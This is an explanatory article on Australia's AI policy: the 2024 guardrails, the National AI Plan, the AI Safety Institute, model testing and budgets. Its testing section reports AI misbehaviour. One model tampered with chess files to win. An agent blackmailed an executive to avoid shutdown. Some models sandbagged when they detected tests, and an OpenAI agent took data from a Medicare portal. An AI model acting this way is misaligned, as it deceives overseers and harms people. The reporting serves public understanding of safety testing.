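# Australia's AI policy and its part in international AI safety work

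## Who makes AI policy in Australia, and the terms of the debate

Australia's AI policy consists of the laws, guidance and public institutions that the federal and state governments use to respond to artificial intelligence. Foreign companies, mostly American, build the leading AI systems that Australians use. Until mid-2026 the federal government relied on voluntary guidance and general laws, such as consumer and privacy law. On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a plan for the Australian Standards for AI, a mandatory national framework that the government hopes to legislate in early 2027. On 10 November he announced a regulator to enforce the framework's safety and security parts.

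Australia also takes part in international work on AI safety. The government sees the country as a "responsible middle-power" in this work. The phrase comes from *Keep Australians safe*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' safety chapter in the December 2025 National AI Plan. A middle power is a state that lacks the weight of a great power and seeks influence through coalitions, expertise and rule-making.

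### Frontier models, tests and rules

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, nearly all of which come from US and Chinese companies. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory* (2026), which gives Australian federal agencies security advice, similarly describes frontier AI as "the most advanced, cutting-edge AI models available". Because the models covered by the term change as the technology improves, a law for frontier AI companies needs a further test of which companies it covers. The test could be based on the computing power used to train a model, or the model's score on a set of dangerous tasks.

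Most Australian businesses use these models as deployers. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Introduction to the standard* defines a deployer as anyone who supplies or uses an AI system to provide a product or service, while developers design, train and test the system. Duties on deployers therefore apply largely to local firms and public services, while duties on frontier developers apply almost wholly to companies with headquarters overseas.

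A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, before or after release. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, summarised one for Australian organisations in April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, had tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic. The model was not dramatically better than earlier ones on single tasks, but it was the first to chain them into a complete intrusion on its own. On some runs it finished a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The network had no active defenders or alerts, and the model frequently stalled at barriers between office systems and industrial controls. Its results kept improving, without a plateau, as the testers allowed it more computing power. Such a result applies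 only to the set-up and amount of computing power tested, and a model that fails may pass with more of it.

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that runs such tests and advises on risks, usually without power to make or enforce rules. A regulator has legal powers and can penalise companies that defy it. The Australian AI Safety Institute is advisory. Under the National AI Plan, existing regulators remain responsible for AI harms in their own fields and draw on the institute's advice. Bird & Bird's *Australian Government to establish AI Safety Institute* noted that the government had released no new binding obligations when it announced the institute. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the proposed regulator would be able to penalise companies that break the new standards.

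Australia began with voluntary rules. The AI Ethics Principles of 2019 are eight statements on fairness, privacy, transparency, accountability and similar matters, which organisations may ignore without penalty. The Voluntary AI Safety Standard of 2024 set out ten more practical steps, and the Guidance for AI Adoption reduced them to six in October 2025. In September 2024, the government unveiled guardrails for high-risk uses of AI, Public Spectrum reported. According to IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*, the government planned to make ten of them mandatory, but the National AI Plan relies on existing law instead.

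Existing law does bind AI companies. A Treasury review concluded that Australians have the same consumer protections for AI products as for traditional goods and services, and the Online Safety Act 2021 provides for enforceable industry codes. The disagreement is over whether these laws are enough. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, thought in August 2025 that they were. According to White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026), the commission's interim report recommended against mandatory guardrails and preferred technology-neutral laws, to avoid discouraging innovation.

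The case for dedicated AI rules is largely that the government needs information from developers before harm occurs. Consumer law usually applies after a product has harmed someone. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* pointed out in 2026 that developers know the most about what their models can do and how they misbehave. A voluntary code does not legally require them to share embarrassing information. The review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with time limits. Albanese has also accepted part of the opposing argument, saying in July 2026 that trying to legislate for every possible risk could mean Australia misses out on investment altogether.

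### A user of foreign models with land to offer

Australians use AI widely. The Australian National University's *Almost half of Australian adults have used Generative AI* (2026) presented research that the university did with Google. *AI usage shows an even gender split*, by the market research company Roy Morgan, estimated that 6.8 million men and 6.7 million women use AI. That is about half of the whole population, including children, which is a higher rate than almost half of adults, so the two surveys probably define use differently.

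The government regards dependence on foreign suppliers as a weakness. In his speech of 15 July 2026, *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese warned against Australia becoming "a data warehouse for AI products made overseas" and leaving its workers at the end of the digital supply chain. Kim and Brown (2026), in a commentary of the same title for the Perth USAsia Centre, a think tank, also argued that reliance on overseas providers leaves the country exposed. They proposed sovereign capability, meaning AI infrastructure and technology under Australian control. It is unclear how much sovereign capability a country can have without building its own frontier model. Local data centres would put computing power under Australian law, but the models running in them could still be foreign-owned.

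Australia has two assets to set against this dependence. One is its membership of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Albanese considers it an advantage for the future, and the Australian Signals Directorate follows frontier AI in close consultation with the other members. The partnership links Australian agencies to those of the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, but it does not by itself oblige a private company to give Australia access to a model or to report a failure.

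Australia's other asset is its abundant space and sunlight, which can help meet data centres' need for land and electricity, though they also need water, which is scarce. In the July speech, Albanese argued that Australia can set the terms because companies need these resources, provided it does so before they build. The planned standards would require large data centres to underwrite new power supply and put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out. But companies can set terms too. The Daily Aus' *Prime Minister says he is setting up an "Office of AI"* reported that Anthropic had tied a $21.6 billion investment plan to clarity on Australian copyright law. A developer that dislikes Australia's terms can also build elsewhere and serve Australian customers over the internet. For safety rules, access to its market therefore probably gives Australia more leverage than its land does,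 and the November announcement covers all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, whether or not they build there.

### Public trust

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the federal privacy regulator, published a survey of 1,511 people on 28 May 2026. Only 4 per cent felt they could trust AI companies, according to Cyber Daily's *Australians' faith in AI is almost non-existent* (2026). As in 2023, 96 per cent wanted some conditions in place before an organisation uses AI in decisions that may affect them. OAIC's *Digital technologies* also records that 79 per cent expected organisations to tell them when they use AI, up from 71 per cent.

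General worry about AI has risen faster than that. The Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank in Sydney, asks Australians to weigh AI's potential benefits to society against its potential risks. Its *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that the share who thought the risks greater rose from 52 per cent in 2024 to 64 per cent in 2026. Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) reported on 16 November that a later poll put the share at 65 per cent. News of the OpenAI breach broke between the two 2026 polls, so it seems to have had little effect on this share.

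Ministers treat distrust as an economic problem because they reason that people who do not trust AI will not use it. A Tech Policy Design Institute survey of more than 2,300 people offers some support for this, with 70 per cent saying they would use AI more if strong rules were in place (Lagonsin, 2026, *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide*). Those answers describe intentions, and about half of adults already use AI without such rules, which suggests that many people use what they do not trust. Few people knew of the government's own efforts by early 2026. Talbot Mills Research's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026) found that 9 per cent of the 2,010 adults polled in January had heard of the AI Safety Institute or the National AI Plan.

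### Who does what

For most of the period, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources had the central role in AI policy. For example, it coordinated the government's response to a Senate inquiry on AI (Australian Government, 2026), consulting the defence and foreign affairs departments among others. The Australian institute is part of the department and researches, measures and tests frontier AI, according to the department's *Artificial intelligence transparency statement*. The National AI Centre writes voluntary guidance for businesses, including the six practices of 2025 and advice on labelling and watermarking AI-generated content.

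The Office of AI, in the Prime Minister's department, has coordinated policy across government since 15 July 2026. Albanese explained the change by saying the response to AI had until then gone "issue-by-issue, sector by sector". The office works with the industry minister, Tim Ayres, and the assistant minister for technology, Andrew Charlton, to design the Australian Standards for AI. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* gives it a brief to set energy, water and copyright requirements and to "unlock AI training in Australia", so the same office has to attract AI companies and draft the rules for them.

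Other ministers remain responsible for AI issues in their own portfolios. The Attorney-General handles copyright and privacy, the Treasurer handles productivity, and the employment minister handles AI at work. The government again put different ministers in charge of different items when it listed its AI consumer safety priorities on 20 July, according to a statement from the Attorney-General's Department. Parliament appointed a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August to run its own inquiry. The committee is due to report on 30 November, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

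The Department of Home Affairs and the Australian Signals Directorate do most of the security work. Home Affairs leads national security policy on AI and sets protective security policy for federal agencies, while the directorate supplies the technical frameworks behind that policy, as iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* shows. The directorate also advises companies, and its April 2026 guidance told them to patch promptly, reduce their exposure to untrusted networks and plan on the assumption that intruders will get in. Home Affairs also acts as a go-between for Anthropic and Australian industry, according to Capital Brief's *Regulators and security agencies sound alarm on frontier AI threat*.

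The eSafety Commissioner is the closest thing Australia has to an AI regulator, although it regulates online harm, not frontier models. The government created the post in 2015, and since December 2025 the commissioner has enforced a ban on social media accounts for children under 16, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The law firm Gadens explains in *Government announces AI consumer safety priorities* that the Online Safety Act works largely through complaints from users, whereas a planned digital duty of care would make companies assess and reduce risks before harm occurs. The government wants that duty to cover AI companies, so a firm such as OpenAI may eventually owe safety duties under two laws, one for online harm and one for frontier models.

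Data61 is the digital research arm of CSIRO, the national science agency, and is not a regulator. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), Data61's research director, Liming Zhu, represented Australia on the expert advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, a multinational review of the evidence on AI risks.

The states and territories influence AI policy most through data centres, because powers over location, energy and water overlap between levels of government. Albanese therefore needed to take the standards to National Cabinet, where the prime minister meets the state and territory leaders. States also run AI programmes for their own public services. South Australia has put $28 million into an Office for AI to lead adoption across its public sector. The office's *About us* page describes it as the first of its kind in the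 country. It is not connected to the similarly named federal Office of AI.

### Timeline

- 2019: The government issues the voluntary AI Ethics Principles.
- 2023: The government consults on a discussion paper, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*.
- September 2024: The government proposes mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI and releases a voluntary standard.
- 25 November 2025: The government announces the Australian AI Safety Institute, to open in early 2026.
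- December 2025: The National AI Plan sets the mandatory guardrails aside in favour of existing law.
- 18 June 2026: An OpenAI agent takes information from a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.
- 15 July 2026: Albanese announces the Australian Standards for AI and opens the Office of AI.
- September 2026: OpenAI tells the government about the June breach, and the government commissions a rapid review.
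- 10 November 2026: Albanese announces the AI safety regulator and accepts all 18 of the review's recommendations.

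## The ten mandatory guardrails proposed in 2024 and set aside in 2025

In September 2024 the Australian Government proposed ten legal duties, called guardrails, for organisations that develop or use high-risk AI. Fifteen months later it chose to rely on existing law instead. The consultation paper *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, set out the duties, a test for when they would apply and three ways to write them into law. The department considered Australia's regulatory system "not fit for purpose" to respond to the distinct risks of AI. An earlier consultation had found broad agreement that voluntary commitments by companies are not enough to prevent harm.

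### Which AI counts as high-risk

An organisation would have judged most AI systems by their use. It would have considered whether an intended or foreseeable use could harm:

- a person's human rights, including protection from discrimination
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position or reputation, or something of similar importance to them
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
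- the wider economy, society, environment or rule of law.

The organisation would then have weighed how severe, widespread and likely the harm was, and how far any precautions reduced it. The department wanted low-risk uses, such as planning parcel deliveries, to be exempt from the duties. It also considered a fixed list of high-risk uses, like the one in the EU's AI Act, but warned that a list could include harmless systems. The disadvantage of principles is that each organisation has to judge its own case and may be too lenient.

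A test based on use does not suit general-purpose models, because nobody can foresee everything that people will do with them. The department therefore proposed to apply the guardrails to all of them. Its definition covered any model that can serve, or be adapted to serve, a variety of purposes, which would include many small models as well as frontier ones. The department also asked for views on narrower tests, such as a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ computing operations, or the advice of a scientific panel.

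### The duties, applied to a recruitment tool

In one of the department's examples, software that scans CVs and decides whether a person suits a job would be high-risk, because it can affect access to work and discriminate against certain groups. Software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not be. The department noted that Amazon had abandoned an AI hiring program that favoured men over women.

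Suppose a software company builds a CV-screening tool and a supermarket chain uses it to shortlist applicants. The tool could breach applicants' rights, disadvantage whole groups and significantly affect each person it rejects. The harm could be widespread, since the chain may receive thousands of applications and other employers may use the same tool. The software company would be the developer and the supermarket chain would be the deployer. Their duties would be roughly as follows.

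| Guardrail | Software company | Supermarket chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publish who is responsible for compliance | Publish who oversees the tool in use |
| 2. Risk management | Identify and reduce risks such as sex or race bias | Follow the developer's instructions and manage risks specific to its own hiring |
| 3. Data governance | Check the quality and origin of the training data, and store it securely | Do the same for any data it adds |
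| 4. Testing and monitoring | Test the tool before sale and refine it afterwards | Watch for new risks in use |
| 5. Human oversight | Design the tool so that people can understand it and intervene | Train recruiters to interpret its output |
| 6. Informing people | Make AI-generated content possible to label, where feasible | Tell applicants that AI informs the decision |
| 7. Complaints | No separate duty | Let applicants challenge a result |
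| 8. Sharing information | Explain the tool's abilities, limits and risks to the supermarket | Report failures to the software company |
| 9. Records | Keep technical documents on design, data and testing | Keep records of how it uses the tool |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Show compliance before the tool goes on the market | Possibly repeat the assessment after significant changes |

The department left open whether the developer, an outside assessor or a government body would carry out the conformity assessment. Much of the scheme's strictness depended on this choice, because a company that assesses itself has an interest in passing.

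If the tool ran on a large language model from a company such as OpenAI, that company would have to manage the foreseeable risks of its clients' uses and carry out adversarial testing by deliberately trying to draw out dangerous behaviour. Under the record-keeping guardrail, any organisation training a state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous capabilities would also have to disclose the training run to the Australian Government.

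Australian law already prohibits employers from rejecting applicants because of their race or sex. The guardrails would mainly have given rejected applicants evidence. At present, an applicant may not know that software made the decision, and has no easy way to find out how it treated other people. The guardrails' notices, test results and records would have made a discrimination claim easier to prove.

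### Three ways to make the guardrails law

The department asked for comment on three legal routes:

- **Amending existing laws one by one.** Businesses and regulators already know these laws, and each regulator could adapt the guardrails to its field. But regulators might define AI differently or give the work low priority. They could also impose duties before a product's sale only where their laws already allow this, as the law on medicines and medical devices does.
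- **A framework law.** Parliament would set one list of definitions and duties, which would bind nobody until it amended other laws to refer to them. Existing regulators would then enforce the duties with their existing powers. This would make the rules more consistent, but it might still not reach developers.
- **A single AI Act.** The duties would bind organisations directly, and an independent regulator would enforce them. The Act could cover developers in every sector. Its main risks were duplication and the time and money needed to set up a regulator.

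For the CV tool, amending existing laws might impose new duties on the supermarket but not the software company, while an AI Act would bind both. To limit duplication, the department suggested that a sector's own law take precedence wherever it met or exceeded the Act's standard. It gave medical devices as an example of a field the Act could exclude.

### The voluntary versions

The Voluntary AI Safety Standard let organisations adopt almost the same practices without waiting for a law. Its first nine guardrails closely matched the proposed mandatory ones, but its tenth covered engagement with the people affected by an organisation's systems rather than conformity assessment. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources presented the standard partly as a preview of future legislation.

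The first version concentrated on deployers, which had the greatest need for guidance. It included procurement advice so that businesses could write the guardrails into contracts with suppliers. This could work for the supermarket, which can choose between recruitment tools, but a small firm buying access to a frontier model probably has little power to change the developer's terms.

On 21 October 2025 the government published the Guidance for AI Adoption, which condensed the ten voluntary guardrails into six essential practices. It came with resources such as editable AI policy templates. One million free places are also available on a short online course based on the guidance (Australian Government, 2026). Condensing the guardrails made the advice easier for small businesses to follow, but the voluntary guidance no longer matched the proposed law point by point.

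### The case for relying on existing law

The Productivity Commission published *Harnessing data and digital technology* as an interim report on 5 August 2025 and as a final report on 10 December. In the interim report, it recommended that the government pause the guardrails until agencies had worked out where existing laws fell short. It thought AI-specific rules should be a last resort, for harms that neither existing laws nor new technology-neutral laws could address.

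A technology-neutral law regulates a harm, whatever tool causes it. In recruitment, for example, the Productivity Commission said the law should address all employers who discriminate against applicants, not only those who do so by using AI recklessly. A rule for AI alone could leave a loophole for other methods and discourage employers from using AI even where it is no more biased than the recruiters it replaces.

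The commission's strongest objection was that the guardrails would overlap with other laws. Some high-risk uses need only existing law, perhaps with amendments. Others need a new law that is not specific to AI, such as the 2024 ban on sharing sexual images without consent, which covers both real images and deepfakes. The guardrails would still have applied to these uses. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices, had found close parallels to all ten guardrails in its existing rules. A company selling an AI medical device might therefore have had to prove the same things twice, with no gain in safety.

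The commission also objected that the guardrails regulated processes, not outcomes. A company could write a risk plan, test its product and keep good records, and still sell something harmful. The commission worried that common chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude would count as high-risk by default. It described the proposal as covering general-purpose models above an unspecified technical threshold, but the department had proposed to cover all general-purpose models, so the commission understated its objection.

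Businesses also raised concerns about cost and investment. Westpac, one of Australia's largest banks, said that financial firms already faced extensive rules and that overly burdensome regulation would make it harder for Australia to compete. The AIIA, a technology industry group, said that uncertainty over new laws had created a "wait-and-see" effect that dampened investment. MYOB, which sells accounting software, wanted to know the timetable, the definition of high-risk settings and who would be liable. Montu, a healthcare company, feared regulatory overreach but said that a lack of clear rules also created risks. The government could have answered these complaints by either finishing the law or dropping it. The Productivity Commission acknowledged that it was hard to know how much such concerns had reduced investment.

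The commission cited the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, as evidence that regulation can deter investment. Studies found that European firms cut data storage by 26 per cent relative to US firms, and that technology venture investment fell by 24 per cent. The average cost of adapting was more than US$3 million for firms with at least 5,000 employees, according to one survey. The commission noted that most of this evidence was short-term. The comparison is also inexact, because the privacy law applies to ordinary handling of personal data across the economy, while the guardrails would have exempted low-risk uses of AI.

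The commission's best-known estimate was that AI could add about $116 billion to GDP, in 2023–24 prices. It started from studies that estimated AI's gains to multifactor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital, at between 0.5 and 13 per cent over a decade. After examining their assumptions, it judged a gain above 2.3 per cent likely. It calculated that a 2.3 per cent gain would raise labour productivity, or output per hour worked, by about 4.3 per cent. At current levels of population, employment and working hours, that gives the $116 billion. The commission called this a "back of the envelope estimate". A multifactor productivity gain of 0.5 per cent would add about $26 billion.

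The $116 billion figure appears to mean extra output per year by the end of the decade, not a ten-year total, since it is 4.3 per cent of about $2.7 trillion, roughly one year of Australian GDP. It is also an estimate of what AI as a whole might add, not of what the guardrails would cost, so rules that slowed adoption slightly would put only a small part of it at risk. The department had cited a similar figure when arguing for the guardrails. Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body, had estimated that generative AI could add $45 billion to $115 billion. The department thought that low public trust was slowing adoption and that rules would speed it up.

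### The case for the guardrails

Supporters of the guardrails could accept that existing law covers many harms and still argue that it often regulates the wrong company. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources pointed out that many Australian laws place duties on businesses that use AI rather than those that develop it. When a business rents a model over the internet, the developer runs and controls it. A supermarket, for example, could be liable for a biased tool without being able to inspect the training data or correct the underlying model.

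This gap matters more in Australia than in the United States because most of the highly capable models come from abroad. Australian regulators have the most contact with local deployers, who know the least about how a model works. The guardrails would have required developers to test their models and share the results, but the department put off the details of enforcement until a legal route was chosen. A duty to disclose training runs would have had little effect on an overseas company that ignored it, unless Australia could impose a serious penalty or restrict the company's access to the Australian market.

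The department also argued that existing laws mostly deal with harm after it happens. An error in a widely used model can spread through many businesses before a court hears the first case. Some sectors have checks before sale, but coverage is uneven. The overlap that the Therapeutic Goods Administration found in medical devices is therefore weak evidence about recruitment software, which needs no comparable approval.

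The Productivity Commission cited two submissions, including the Human Technology Institute's *Submission to the Productivity Commission* (2025), for the view that regulators cannot enforce existing laws without mandatory guardrails. The commission replied that this is not true of all laws. Others said that AI was developing too fast for the government to wait. The Gradient Institute (2025), an AI research organisation, called for a national body to monitor AI's capabilities and risks. Digital Rights Watch, an advocacy group, accused the commission of having "swallowed the AI marketing hype" in *Productivity Commission promotes big tech's regulatory agenda over the rights of Australians* (2025). It argued that pausing the guardrails was at odds with what most Australians wanted.

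The commission itself gave an example that helps the supporters. Australia has specific design rules for imported motor vehicles because the government judged that technology-neutral law could not adequately control the risk of defects. A frontier model resembles an imported car in that the manufacturer is overseas and the buyer can neither see nor repair most faults. If the reasoning holds for cars, it probably holds for some duties on frontier developers.

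The overlap objection is therefore persuasive for medical devices and banking, but much weaker for companies that train general-purpose models. An AI Act could also have reduced overlap by exempting well-regulated sectors, as the department had suggested. Choosing those sectors would have required a careful comparison of existing laws, which is close to what the commission wanted. The two sides disagreed mainly about timing. The commission wanted to find the gaps before deciding on general rules, while supporters thought the department had already found enough. Reviews by individual agencies could also miss the developer of a model used in every sector, since no single agency is responsible for that developer.

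### The National AI Plan

The government was probably moving away from the guardrails before the commission reported. Treasurer Jim Chalmers had already said the government was "overwhelmingly focused on capabilities and opportunities, not just guardrails", according to the National Law Review's *Australian Privacy Law* (2025).

The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 confirmed the change. Its three goals are to capture the economic opportunity of AI, spread its benefits and keep Australians safe. For safety, the plan relies on Australia's "strong existing, largely technology-neutral legal frameworks", supported by the new AI Safety Institute. Fifteen months earlier, the industry department had found the same system unfit for purpose. The government had since amended some laws, but it had not closed the main gap the department identified, the lack of duties on developers.

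Eight days later the commission welcomed the plan in its final report. It also called on the government to finish its reviews of existing law urgently, and to start those that had not begun. The Treasury, the health department and the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) had completed theirs. The TGA found its legislation "largely appropriate" for AI, although many of its findings called for further work on definitions and responsibilities. The government therefore set the guardrails aside before it knew how large the remaining gaps in existing law were.

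The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence had also examined the question, and made 13 recommendations in its final report. Unions told the committee that employers were introducing AI without consulting workers and using it to monitor their performance. The Productivity Commission pointed out that workplace law already requires employers to consult on major changes that significantly affect staff, but unions consider this requirement inadequate for AI.

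The Australian Government replied to the committee in March 2026. It grouped its answers by theme, without accepting or rejecting each recommendation, and repeated that existing laws would remain the foundation of its approach. The reply's chapter on safety and regulation did not mention the guardrails. It listed narrower reforms, including a planned duty of care for online services and restrictions on apps that create fake nude images.

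One reform would give job applicants a small part of what the guardrails offered. From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will require the organisations it covers to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of largely automated decisions they make that affect people's rights or interests. An applicant could probably learn from the supermarket's policy that software screens CVs. The change does not require the supermarket to tell each applicant directly or provide a way to challenge the result, both of which the guardrails would have required. It also does not require the developer to test the tool.

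## The Australian AI Safety Institute

The Australian AI Safety Institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, monitors the harm that AI causes and advises ministers and regulators. The government announced it on 25 November 2025, a week before the National AI Plan set the mandatory guardrails aside. It began work on 2 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*. The institute has no regulatory powers, but ministerial briefs from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, released under freedom of information law as *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), describe it as a key element of Australia's regulatory approach to AI.

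### Mandate, staff and budget

Australia’s AI Safety Institute publishes three goals on its website:

- to analyse and test new AI models and applications
- to help regulators and agencies respond to emerging risks and harms
- to shape the development, use and international governance of AI in Australia's interests.

The second goal partly makes up for the lack of a single agency responsible for general-purpose models. A departmental brief of February 2026 assigned the institute to track how agencies respond to each risk, so that none goes unaddressed. However, the institute cannot order an agency to act, and it does not advise the public. The National AI Centre passes the institute's findings on to businesses.

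In the government's first description of the institute, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton (2025) said it would be able to ensure that AI companies comply with Australian law. The February brief to ministers, however, said that the institute "is not a compliance or enforcement body". These statements can both be true only if the institute finds problems and a regulator, such as the eSafety Commissioner, enforces the law.

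The department planned four teams:

- Emerging AI Risks follows new AI developments and the harms that people already experience.
- Technical AI Safety Evaluation tests models and does safety research.
- AI Risk Advisory advises agencies and works with outside experts and the intelligence community.
- AI Regulatory Engagement handles requests from regulators, tracks what they do about risks and follows changes in the law.

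Only one of the institute's four teams tests models, so it is as much a policy office as a laboratory. It is a branch within a division of the industry department. Its head is Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist who previously led AI work at the Royal Australian Air Force. Professor Paul Salmon was due to start as its safety science research lead in July 2026. Other staff have worked at the UK AI Security Institute and Google's main AI laboratory, DeepMind.

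The Australian Government's *Mid-Year Economic and Fiscal Outlook 2025–26* gave the institute $29.8 million over four years. This comprises $3.6 million in 2025–26, $10.5 million in 2026–27, $7.8 million in 2027–28 and $8.0 million in 2028–29, followed by $7.9 million a year. News reports often put the total at $29.9 million, probably because the rounded yearly amounts add up to that. Funding peaks in 2026–27, the institute's first full year, and falls by about a quarter the year after. Some of the early money probably pays for setting up computer systems, and the later budgets leave little room for growth.

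### The first projects

In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech in Sydney on 7 July 2026, Charlton called the institute "a national testing capability". He said it had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. The department had planned to have in-house testing ready by 30 April, so the work started only slightly late. Charlton also described the institute as "inside the engine rooms of frontier AI", which suggests that companies had shown it more than the public can see. But he did not specify the models, risks or results, and testing a frontier model does not necessarily require special access.

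Charlton gave more detail about two research projects. One, with the Gradient Institute, concerns networks of AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision. In his example, every business in a future city has agents that negotiate contracts, manage deliveries and answer customers, and the agents increasingly deal with one another. The network could fail even if each agent worked as its owner intended, just as traffic jams can form when every driver obeys the rules. A malicious instruction or a mistake could also spread from one agent to the next. Testing each agent alone would miss both problems, and no single company can see the whole network.

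This project is developing a framework that later tests could use to understand such risks. It draws on existing expertise outside government. In 2025, before the Australian institute opened, the Gradient Institute published a report on the risks of multi-agent systems and took part in three joint tests with the International Network, the group of national AI safety institutes and equivalent bodies.

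CSIRO leads the other project, with support from the Australian institute and British partners. The researchers are studying alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and in particular how people can oversee and verify the work of capable AI systems at scale. A manager can check one page of an AI system's work, but not the thousands of steps that a group of agents might take in a day. The manager may also be unable to judge the work if the system knows more about the subject. Charlton expected results later in 2026.

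### How an institute tests a model

Testers have to get access to a model, choose which risks to examine, run the tests and report the results.

The type of access testers have limits what they can learn. With public access, they send requests to the same product any customer uses and study the answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024) described tests of publicly available models on hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomous action and the strength of their safeguards. Public access is enough to show that a released model can do something dangerous, but it is less useful for ruling that out. If a model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the tester does not know whether it is incapable of answering or its safeguards blocked the answer.

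Deep access includes things the developer does not release, such as an unfinished model, a version without safeguards, the model's full written reasoning, details of its training and the results of the company's own tests. A version without safeguards would help settle the question about the pathogen. Access before release also gives the developer time to fix a fault before customers encounter it. At the deepest level, testers examine the calculations inside the model. This usually requires the company's cooperation, unless the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone with enough computing power can then run and inspect it.

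Once they have access, testers need to turn a broad worry into a question that a test can answer. The Australian institute's early job advertisements listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, hacking, loss of control, influence over public opinion and wider risks to society, according to the blog hey.paris. "Could this model help a terrorist?" is too vague to test. It might be more useful to ask whether the model can find the mistake a beginner has made in a laboratory procedure. Testers then need tasks of known difficulty and a standard of comparison, such as how well a beginner does with only a search engine. They should also decide beforehand what result would cause concern, or they may be tempted to explain away a bad one.

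Software runs many of the tests. In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute released its own testing program, Inspect, for anyone to use. In a typical test of an agent, the program gives the model a task and some tools inside an isolated computer system, records each step and scores the outcome. Testers repeat the task because a model can act differently each time. They also vary the instructions because a poor score may only reflect bad wording.

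The record of a model's steps can matter more than its score, because the score alone may not show whether the model cheated. Charlton described an experiment in which researchers told leading models to beat a powerful chess program. In dozens of games, one model that was losing altered the files that stored the positions of the pieces, and its opponent resigned.

Simulations let testers look for behaviour that would be too dangerous to test for real. In another of Charlton's examples, an AI agent managing a fictional company's email found out that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The agent chose blackmail in 96 per cent of trials. Researchers had designed the situation to tempt the model, so the figure does not show how often an agent would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Tests can also understate the danger, which makes a bad result stronger evidence than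 a good one. Weatherall (2026) noted in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI* that some models have detected that they were being tested and deliberately underperformed.

Charlton argued that testing was finding such behaviour before it could appear in the real world. The OpenAI agent's breach of the Medicare portal had happened 19 days before he spoke, though the government did not yet know of it. Testing cannot replace a duty to report incidents, because some failures appear only when a system interacts with real websites and users.

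Finally, testers report what they found. They may tell the developer first, so that it can fix any faults, and publish a version without details that would help an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute also combines its results to show trends. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 found that models' success rate on hacking tasks had risen from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025. Such trends can help a government prepare for future models as well as judge current ones.

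### Whether the budget is enough

Independent senator David Pocock asked at a Senate hearing why the institute had much less money than its counterparts in the United Kingdom and Canada (Dudley-Nicholson, *AI on a budget*, AAP). The differences look smaller for some countries when the budgets are compared per year. The figures below are in Australian dollars and come from the budget papers, Dudley-Nicholson and Weatherall. The last column uses rounded populations of 28 million for Australia, 41 million for Canada, 6 million for Singapore and 69 million for the United Kingdom.

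| Institute | Reported funding | Average per year | Per resident per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | $29.8 million over four years | $7.5 million | 27 cents |
| Canada | $50 million over five years | $10 million | 24 cents |
| Singapore | $11 million a year | $11 million | $1.80 |
| United Kingdom | $120 million a year | $120 million | $1.70 |

The cost of testing a model does not depend on a country's population, so total yearly spending matters more than spending per resident. Australia spends slightly more per resident than Canada, but Britain's yearly total is 16 times Australia's. If each employee cost $200,000 a year including overheads, Australia's average budget would pay for about 37 people across all four teams, with nothing left for computing. The UK AI Security Institute mentions more than 30 technical staff on its website, but that is probably an early count, since its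 budget could pay for several hundred people.

*Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, a commentary published in Pearls and Irritations before the institute opened, called for funding of up to $100 million a year. It argued that Britain's institute gets early access to new models because it is well funded, and said it had been able to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview when Australia could not. Funding is probably only part of the reason. The British institute opened in November 2023, two and a half years before Australia's. Google DeepMind is based in London, and in 2024 the institute announced an office in San Francisco to be closer to American researchers. Australia could not buy those advantages quickly. Still, a company has little reason to share an unreleased model with a body that lacks the staff to test it.

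The budget may also affect who applies to work at the institute. In late 2025 Good Ancestors, an Australian policy charity, surveyed 139 professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reports that more than half said funding below $10 million a year would stop them from taking a job there. The institute's budget exceeds that level only in 2026–27. Failure First, an AI safety blog, reported that 77 per cent recommended at least $25 million a year and over half recommended more than $50 million. People in the field could benefit from a larger institute, so the budgets they recommended are weaker evidence than their answers about which jobs they would refuse.

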